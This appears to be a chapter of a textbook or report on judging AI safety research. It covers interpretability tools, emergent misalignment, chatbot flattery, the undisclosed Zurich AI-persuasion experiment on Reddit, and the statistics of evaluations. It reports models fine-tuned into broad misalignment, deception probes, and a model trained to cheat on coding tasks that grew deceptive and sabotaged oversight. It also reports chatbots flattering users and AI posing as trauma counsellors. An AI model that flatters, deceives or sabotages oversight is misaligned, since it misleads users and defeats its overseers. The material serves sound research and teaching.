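A probe, the type of classifier that researchers used to look for signs of test recognition, takes such a list as input. To build one for deception, a researcher runs honest and deceptive passages through the model, saves one layer's activations for each passage, and labels each list as honest or deceptive. Training then finds a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive passages and low for honest ones. The researcher then tests the probe on passages that weren't used in training.

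If the probe does well, the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but the model may not use that information. Suppose two numbers inside a model each record whether a request is harmful, and only the first affects whether the model refuses. A probe that reads the second number will be right every time, yet setting that number to zero will not change the model's refusals. Zech and colleagues faced the same problem with their pneumonia model, because the hospital could be identified from the X-rays whether or not the model relied on it.

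The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the label. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest material that resembled deception, including obvious sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and requests to translate a deceptive line or recite it as an actor. The probes often flagged this material as deceptive, probably because they had learned the tone or subject matter of deceptive passages. That would make them unreliable monitors for a chatbot that writes fiction.

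To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and watch the output. One method starts with a direction, often the average activations on one kind of text minus the average on another. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

In ablation, the researcher removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If the activations are (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). The calculation is the same in a model with thousands of numbers per token.

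If steering produces a behaviour, the direction is enough to cause it at that strength, though strong steering may put the model into a state that no ordinary text would. If ablation stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that direction, at least on the prompts tested. Both conclusions require checking that the model can still do other things, because damage that makes a model produce gibberish would also stop it from deceiving. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study of refusals by Arditi and colleagues as a good example. Arditi and colleagues found a direction linked to refusing, removed it, saw the refusals disappear, and confirmed that scores on general tests barely changed.

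Both methods require the researcher to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to let the activations suggest the categories. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

The sparse autoencoder that Vetter and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Training adjusts the features until the weighted sums of the active ones come close to the model's real activations. A person or a language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "sarcasm". The label is a guess about what the feature responds to. Researchers still have to steer with the feature to learn whether it affects the model's behaviour.

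| Tool | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information that predicts the label | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering | Adding this direction is enough to cause the behaviour | Whether ordinary text ever causes it this way |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on this direction on the tested prompts | Whether the direction has the meaning in its label |
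| Sparse autoencoder | A few features can approximately rebuild the activations | Whether the features are the units the model computes with |

### OpenAI's search inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, that model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

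They then trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much more active each had become, steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. To avoid counting nonsense as misaligned, they limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

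The feature with the strongest effect was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

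Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from the text in its first stage of training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and these characters also behave badly in other ways. The feature might also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment required 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

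The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew the misbehaviour, could provoke it with a few prompts, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. A developer looking for an unknown fault after months of training would have none of these advantages.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the search in GPT-4o, but the Bonn group carried out a similar one in its four open models. A feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to requests for an "evil" chatbot raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Subtracting features from misaligned models lowered the rate to about 1% in the best cases. However, only a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment, and the features that changed most during fine-tuning weren't the most effective for steering. Subtracting some of the features that could cause misalignment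 didn't remove it.

To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for passages that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written style must therefore contribute something beyond the subject matter.

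### Rival explanations

The persona account is one of several, and there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between them. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. That can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues produced it in a version of Qwen that had never been trained as an assistant, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

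Soligo and colleagues asked why a model doesn't learn only the narrow lesson, and showed that it can. When they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, it learned to give bad medical advice and little else. But the general solution, which is to be harmful everywhere, fitted the training data better and held up better when the weights were slightly disturbed. On this view, training tends to find the broad version because it is easier to reach, much as going right was easier for the CoinRun program to learn. This explains why misalignment spreads, but not why being harmful everywhere is so easy for a language model to learn. The persona account offers a possible reason.

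The most direct challenge to the persona account is a University of Chicago paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, in which Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. For 822 real user prompts, they measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was near zero on average for models instructed to act evil, so fine-tuning seems to do something different from switching on an evil character.

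That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from each model's best layer. Predicting how a model will answer one particular prompt would be much harder. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict which prompts will get misaligned answers afterwards.

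In an experiment that doesn't depend on correlations, Li and colleagues also rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when the format no longer matched the original. If a model learned only the malice in its training data, changing the format should matter much less.

Their last test checked a claim from earlier work that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal direction for misalignment. For two kinds of advice in the open model Olmo, the directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, they were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%.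 A defence that assumes all models share one misalignment direction, and removes it, could therefore make some models worse.

These findings rule out a single mechanism for misalignment that works the same way in every model. They fit a looser version of the persona account, in which different data strengthen different characters and a prompt's resemblance to the training data affects when they appear. Wang and colleagues had already found that insecure code and bad advice activated different sets of features. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that shared parts can do different jobs, so finding the same parts active in two misaligned models wouldn't show that the models work the same way.

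### Tests that embarrassed the tools

Sparse autoencoders became popular because their features are often easy to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol tried them on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so they couldn't contain a concept such as deception, but in many settings the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A likely reason is that text has patterns of its own, and even a random network responds differently to different words.

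In the same year, Stanford researchers released AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting concepts in two Gemma models and steering the models towards them. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than any steering method. A simple difference between two averages was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

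Arad, Mueller and Belinkov answered part of this later in 2025. They found that many features respond to a subject in the input but have little effect on the output. When they discarded these features, steering with autoencoders became two to three times as effective, and nearly as effective as methods that learn from labelled examples. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely compare against random models and to stop treating a good interpretability score as proof that a feature matters, but they don't recommend abandoning autoencoders either.

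*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) went further and randomised the autoencoder itself, leaving part of it at or near its random starting values. Fully trained autoencoders always rebuilt the activations significantly better. On two more practical tests, finding a concept and editing the model's behaviour, they were significantly better in only 41 of 60 comparisons. With three training runs per version, the study could easily have missed small differences, but a method that needs a lot of computation ought to beat a partly random version by a wider margin than that.

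The work on emergent misalignment holds up better under this kind of test. Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from among those that had changed most during fine-tuning. In the three models for which they report averages, the random features produced between 0.06% and 0.20% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their labels. The labels therefore contained useful information, even though most of the chosen features did very little. The autoencoder helped the researchers find features to test, and steering provided the evidence that some of them affected misalignment.

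Gupta and colleagues want authors to state which of three claims they are making: that a model behaves in some way, that the behaviour has harmful effects, or that the behaviour has a particular cause. They argue that a behavioural finding can already justify monitoring or disclosure, in reply to the objection that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. This seems right, because a developer can reasonably respond to a misaligned answer before anyone knows which feature produced it, as long as nobody presents a guess about the feature as fact.

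### From a small model to a large one

A finding from an experiment on a small model may apply to language models in general or only to that model. It is easiest to check whether the failure itself also occurs in large models. Emergent misalignment does, appearing in models ranging from half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1.

How the failure changes with model size is much less clear. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues argue that the effect grows with scale, which is part of their reason for calling it "emergent". They cite the OpenAI models, the results of Turner and colleagues, and two studies that found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. But Turner and colleagues found an exception in the Gemma family.

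Domingues and colleagues, who trained all their models by the same procedure, found no clear relationship with size.

| Model | Average score over eight behaviours |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Here Qwen3-32B changed less than Qwen3-8B, the opposite of the earlier result. Some of Ministral's bad answers may be mistakes, since it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability. In Qwen3.8, the add-on method reached the attention components, which combine information from different words, in only 16 of 64 layers, so the model may look resistant because the training changed so little of it. Each entry in the table also depends on a single training run per dataset. Even so, the choice of model would have changed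 a group's conclusion, from alarm if it tested only Ministral to believing the problem had gone away if it tested only Qwen3.8.

Training on the original insecure-code data made GPT-4o give misaligned answers 20% of the time. On the same eight questions, the average for these eight open models trained on that data was 0.00, though the data did increase discrimination. The difference could come from the models, the training settings or the judges. A researcher who had started with small open models might never have discovered emergent misalignment, so finding nothing in a small model is weak evidence that a large one is safe.

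The contrast between harmful data and control data has carried over most reliably from one model to another. In GPT-4o, the four models at Bonn and the ETH Zurich benchmark, training on harmful answers caused misalignment and training on matched good answers caused almost none, but the rates ranged from nearly zero to 50%. Results from a smaller model are therefore a better guide to which of two datasets is more dangerous for a larger model than to how dangerous either one is.

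There is also some evidence that the cause is similar. The feature that caused most misalignment in Gemma 3 27B resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, and in both models steering with the feature could increase or decrease misalignment. But different teams named these features by reading the passages that activated them, and features with similar labels can do different things. A stricter test would be to make a prediction from small models and check it on a large one. Suppose a group finds that rewriting bad advice as code halves misalignment in models with one, three and eight billion weights. It could publish a prediction for a model with 70 billion before running the experiment. If a company sells fine-tuning for its frontier model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, the group could test the prediction there too, without seeing the weights.

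These experiments differ from the training of a commercial model in data as well as size. Most of the datasets consist of bad answers that a language model wrote for the purpose. When Wang and colleagues used real human-written data, misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. They also studied a more realistic cause of failure by training a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment because the standard questions didn't detect this different kind of failure.

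## Testing with people and with products in use

Researchers can run nearly all the tests described so far without users, but some failures occur only when a person uses the model. If a patient forgets to mention a symptom and a chatbot doesn't ask about it, the advice may be wrong even if the model answers questions about the illness accurately. The patient may also misunderstand good advice. A benchmark that gives the model a complete description of the case will miss both problems.

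Universities are well placed to study such failures because they employ people experienced in research on humans. Psychologists know how to measure attitudes, doctors can write realistic cases and recognise dangerous advice, and medical schools have run randomised trials for decades. Universities also have ethics boards, which review a study's risks and consent plans before researchers recruit anyone.

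### An audit of products on sale

In an outside audit, researchers test a product without the company's help, using it as any customer could. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China. Buolamwini was at MIT and Gebru was at Microsoft Research.

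Existing collections of faces were poor tests because they contained few people with darker skin. In one, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin, so a program could misclassify a third of these women and its overall error rate would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where many members are women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin colours.

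The table gives the share of faces that each program misread in 2017, and the share of darker-skinned women it misread when researchers repeated the test in August 2018.

| Company | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
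| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could move their error rates by five or six points, far less than the gap between them and lighter-skinned men. Photo quality was a more serious rival explanation, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. South Africa's portraits were consistent and included both skin types, so Buolamwini and Gebru analysed them separately. The programs misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women there and at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men. Photo quality therefore can't explain most of the gap, though other features that go along with skin colour, such as face shape, may contribute to it if they were rare in the training data.

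All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit's publication. The retest also covered two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's program misread 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller company, misread 22.5%. This pattern suggests that publicly naming companies pushed them to act. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, because they may have improved since then too.

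IBM's own test of its new version found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the retest. The company had counted only answers for which the program was more than 99% confident. An outside audit is useful partly because the company doesn't choose the scoring rule. But the repairs covered only one task, and a later US government study of 189 face-recognition programs still found many more false matches for African American and Asian faces than for white ones.

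### What patients get from a chatbot

An audit of this kind needs photographs of people but no users. With a chatbot, the result also depends on what the user types and how they interpret the reply. A trial led from Oxford, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026, measured this effect on medical advice. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants imagined having the symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them, and chose a response on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Random assignment makes the four groups similar on average, so a large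 difference in their results can be attributed to the tools.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned chatbot named a relevant condition in 47.0% of cases and did at least as well as the chatbot users at choosing the right action.

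In the transcripts, many people described their symptoms incompletely, for example by mentioning stomach pain but not where it was. GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations, well below its score when given the full scenario. Participants often left that condition out of their answers, perhaps because the chatbot had mentioned it alongside several wrong ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

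Participants were pretending to be ill, and somebody in real pain might describe it either more or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether they do, because the 2024 models already did well when they had all the facts.

### Measuring the effect of flattery

A chatbot can also harm its users by changing their judgement. Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon followed their test of 11 models with experiments on people. They released a first version of the study in October 2025 and published a fuller one in *Science* in March 2026.

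Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the replies and checked its labels against human ones. It reliably distinguished explicit approval from explicit disapproval, but not implicit approval from neutrality, so their main measure of flattery counts only explicit approval and disapproval.

The researchers also tested models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, in addition to advice questions and forum quarrels. Models approved of these acts in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be an average of percentage-point differences rather than a ratio, since the gaps on the three datasets were 48, 51 and 47 points.

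Three experiments tested whether such approval affects people. In two, participants read about a quarrel, imagined being the person forum users had blamed, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

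Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. The table gives the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
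| Imagined quarrel, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right averaged roughly 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, this difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, and the difference in willingness to repair was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on willingness to repair is modest, but it came from a single conversation.

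Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after disapproval and 50% after approval. The messages are better evidence than the ratings because writing an apology is closer to making one than ticking a number.

In the live chat, people also rated the approving model's replies 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement about as much. Labelling advice as AI-written may therefore do little to protect readers.

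The main weakness is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the effect of flattery can't be separated from the effect of disapproval. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves 5.0 in the live experiment, then flattery added only 0.2 points and disapproval took away 0.8. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral chatbot is hard to build because people often read neutral replies as approval. A group that rated its quarrels without using a chatbot would have avoided this problem.

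The live experiment also had no independent verdict on who was to blame. Some participants may have been in the right and had good reason not to apologise. The evidence that flattery distorts judgement therefore comes mainly from the imagined quarrels, where forum users had agreed that the person was wrong. All the participants were English speakers in the United States, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

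### Which users, where and for how long

Researchers can have a language model play the user instead of recruiting people. This is cheap and repeatable, and it lets them test conversations that would be dangerous for a real person, such as one about suicide. But simulated users may communicate better than real ones. When the Oxford group had a model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, far more often than real participants did. Simulated users are therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how many people those failures will affect.

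Real participants may still behave unnaturally if the situation is artificial. In the flattery experiments, flattery's effect on people's belief that they were right was about half as large when they discussed their own quarrels as when they imagined themselves in the first set of written ones. This may be because people have firmer views about their own lives. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the quarrels and the wording of the replies, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

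A laboratory study gives researchers control over what each participant sees, but participants know that someone is studying them. In a field study, people use a product for their own reasons, often without knowing about the study. Researchers have less control over what else influences these users and may be unable to ask them what they thought.

The length of a study matters because a chatbot's influence might build up with use or fade as people learn how it behaves. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial that followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence on it. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants largely decided how much to use it, so heavy use might have made people lonely or lonely people might have used it more. Participants also drop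 out of long studies, and if those upset by a chatbot leave first, it will look safer than it is.

Small effects need large groups. For a comparison of two equal groups, a common rule is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An effect of 0.2 needs 400 people per group, as in the live flattery experiment, and an effect of 0.1 needs 1,600.

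Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people for the live study and screened out 881, mostly because they couldn't recall a suitable quarrel. The other 832 completed it, including 32 who failed an attention check. Each was paid $4 for a 20-minute session, or about $3,300 in total. At the same rate, weekly sessions with 800 people over 12 weeks would cost about $38,000, before allowing for dropouts, which helps explain why most studies last one session.

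### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Field experiments create an ethical problem when telling people about the study would change how they behave. Researchers at the University of Zurich dealt with this badly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted comments written by language models (1,783, according to The Decoder) without telling the forum's users or moderators. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing someone's view.

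The CMV Mod Team (2025) described the comments in *META*, a post to the forum's members. The models had written as if they were a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model had used the posting history of the person being persuaded to guess that person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics.

The university's ethics commission had approved a study of arguments based on people's values, but the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without asking the commission again. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the commission had also advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but they were not legally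 bound to follow this advice.

The researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that disclosure would have made the experiment unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also checked each comment for harm before posting it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes two critics who thought the experiment had done harm anyway. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado rejected the claim that deceiving people this way was low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people, which could ruin a forum for debate.

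Research without consent is sometimes acceptable. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that before allowing it she would check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge would be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers should then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. A study inside a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission.

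The Zurich experiment fails several of these tests. Hurst thought it was probably not low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist, but she said she might not have foreseen this if she had reviewed the plan. The moderators had helped other researchers who asked first, but they would have refused this request. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. One weakness of that method is that raters can find an argument persuasive without changing their own views. Researchers could come closer to measuring such changes by recruiting people who agree to debate strangers, knowing that some may be AI.

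The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's members in April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with communities before experiments. It initially argued that the findings were too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The persuasion result therefore remains a preliminary figure that other groups can't properly check.

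In the flattery experiments, researchers also didn't tell participants that they had instructed the chatbot to take a side. But these participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers had steered them towards low-stakes quarrels. Afterwards the researchers told each participant which version of the chatbot they had used and explained that its opinion was not a real judgement of them. Stanford's ethics board had approved the plan.

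Studies that only use public posts raise milder versions of the same questions. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of research using Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% of the studies mentioned an ethics board or something similar. Some of the others may have had approval without mentioning it. People who describe a family quarrel on a public forum may not expect it to appear in a benchmark, and someone can often identify them by searching for a quoted sentence.

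### Conversations that outsiders can't see

Even a good experiment can't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and flatters the user in half of those about quarrels. If 2% of conversations are about quarrels, it flatters 10,000 times a day, but if 0.1% are, it does so only 500 times. A university can measure the flattery rate, but the share of conversations about quarrels is in the company's usage logs. The logs contain private matters, so companies have good reason not to share them, but this lack of access is partly why there is so little outside research on deployed systems.

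Some researchers have collected conversations by offering a free chatbot to people who agree to have their chats recorded. WildChat, released in 2024, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT collected this way. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, contains another million, held with 25 models on a website where people tried out and compared chatbots. Safety benchmarks often lack real requests like those in both datasets, and using them can improve a benchmark's construct validity.

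These collections are less useful for estimating how the public uses chatbots. People who seek out a free research chatbot probably include more programmers and hobbyists than the general public does, and people who know that strangers will read their conversations may leave out the most personal subjects. The models also go out of date. A group can send the old opening messages to a new model, but the later messages are harder to reuse because they respond to what the old model wrote.

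Donated data can fill some of these gaps. Many chatbots let users download their history, which they can give to researchers along with answers to a questionnaire. Researchers can then see how someone used the real product over months and ask what happened next. In 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. With so many messages per person, they could study how the conversations developed, but they couldn't estimate how common such harm is because they had chosen people who reported it.

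A more representative study would invite a random sample of users to donate their conversations, then compare those who agreed with those who refused, at least on age and how much they use the chatbot. It would also need to protect people who never agreed to take part, since a donated conversation about a quarrel usually describes the other person too.

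## Checking that a result holds

Suppose a group tests two chatbots, and one gives harmful replies to 8% of the prompts and the other to 12%. The second chatbot may be more dangerous, or the difference may be due to chance in the choice of prompts. A careful reader looks at the number of prompts first, because that takes one line of arithmetic, and leaves checks that require other people's code or new experiments for later.

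### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test prompts as a random sample from all the prompts that researchers could have used. The failure rate on the sample will differ somewhat from the rate on the larger collection. If a share p of n independent prompts produces failures, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

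A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, p. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of studies.

With 100 prompts per chatbot, the interval for the 12% rate runs from 5.6% to 18.4%. The standard error of the gap between the chatbots is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 4.2 percentage points. The interval for the four-point gap runs from −4.3 to 12.3 percentage points, so the chatbot that looked safer may actually be less safe.

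A group can work out in advance how many prompts it needs if it guesses the two failure rates, p₁ and p₂:

prompts per chatbot ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 in the sample-size formula is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling a rate of 8% from one of 12% takes about 880 prompts per chatbot, and telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this kind of calculation.

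The usual formula doesn't work when no failures are observed, because it gives a standard error of zero. Ruling out a failure rate of ε takes about 3/ε independent trials without a failure, so observing no failures in 300 trials still allows a true rate of about 1%.

Many safety tests reword a few harmful requests several times, so their prompts aren't independent. If 300 prompts consist of 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the test gives only 30 independent results. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. Most tests fall between this case and full independence. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for the shared passages, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

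Collecting several answers to each question makes a model's score more precise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Collecting more answers can't cut the variance by more than two-thirds in this example, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen. Miller advises against reducing the randomness in a model's answers to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make the estimate noisier.

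Giving both chatbots the same prompts takes no extra work and often helps more. The group analyzes the difference between the two chatbots' scores on each prompt, so prompts that are hard for both add less noise. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) With the same correlation, telling 8% from 12% would take about 450 prompts instead of 880.

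With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 40%. Klem and Peters corrected for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, is less strict but gives the same protection. With ten comparisons, the strongest result has to pass a threshold of 5%/10, the next 5%/9, and so on until one fails.

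### Training randomness

Testing one trained model on thousands of prompts gives a precise score for that model. A claim about a training method requires testing more than one model, because training the same way twice gives two different models. The computer sets the starting weights and the order of the examples using random numbers, which it generates from a number called the seed.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), even though it was due to chance. A comparison of two methods with five runs each could therefore show an improvement where none exists. At the time, some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best ones. Agarwal and colleagues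 later re-evaluated more than 16 prominent reinforcement learning papers and concluded that many of the algorithms weren't the improvements their inventors had claimed.

Image classifiers vary less between random seeds, but enough to matter when researchers compete over a single percentage point. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% for one way of training on CIFAR-10, with some seeds above 95%. To test whether those seeds gave better models, the researchers split the test images in two and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After long training, there was almost no relationship, which means the best seeds had mostly produced models that happened to suit those particular images.

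The usual error bars for fine-tuned language models can be far too short. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated a fine-tuning run with new seeds and the same data, settings and test. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that papers normally quote.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many training runs it takes to support a claimed improvement in reinforcement learning. A gain of five percentage points takes 16 runs of each method, three points takes 44, and two points takes about 99. These figures match the 16/d² rule for studies with people if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about five points. Researchers have to measure that deviation across separate training runs, because the spread across prompts or across saved copies from a single run is a different quantity.

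No university group will fine-tune a large model 99 times for each method, but many safety claims concern much larger effects, which take fewer runs to confirm. At Bonn, Llama-3.1-8B had a misalignment rate of 23% to 27% after fine-tuning on bad advice and at most 0.4% after good advice. If runs there also vary by about five points, two or three per dataset would be enough to confirm that gap, but confirming the four-point difference between bad medical and bad security advice would take about 25 runs of each.

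*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 papers on language processing and judged that more than half used seeds in risky ways. One risky practice is to fix a single seed so that others can replicate the result, which may not be typical. The article also objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed. This objection seems too strict for a first check, since varying the seed does catch differences due to luck, but a group with computing to spare should vary other settings too.

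### Data leakage

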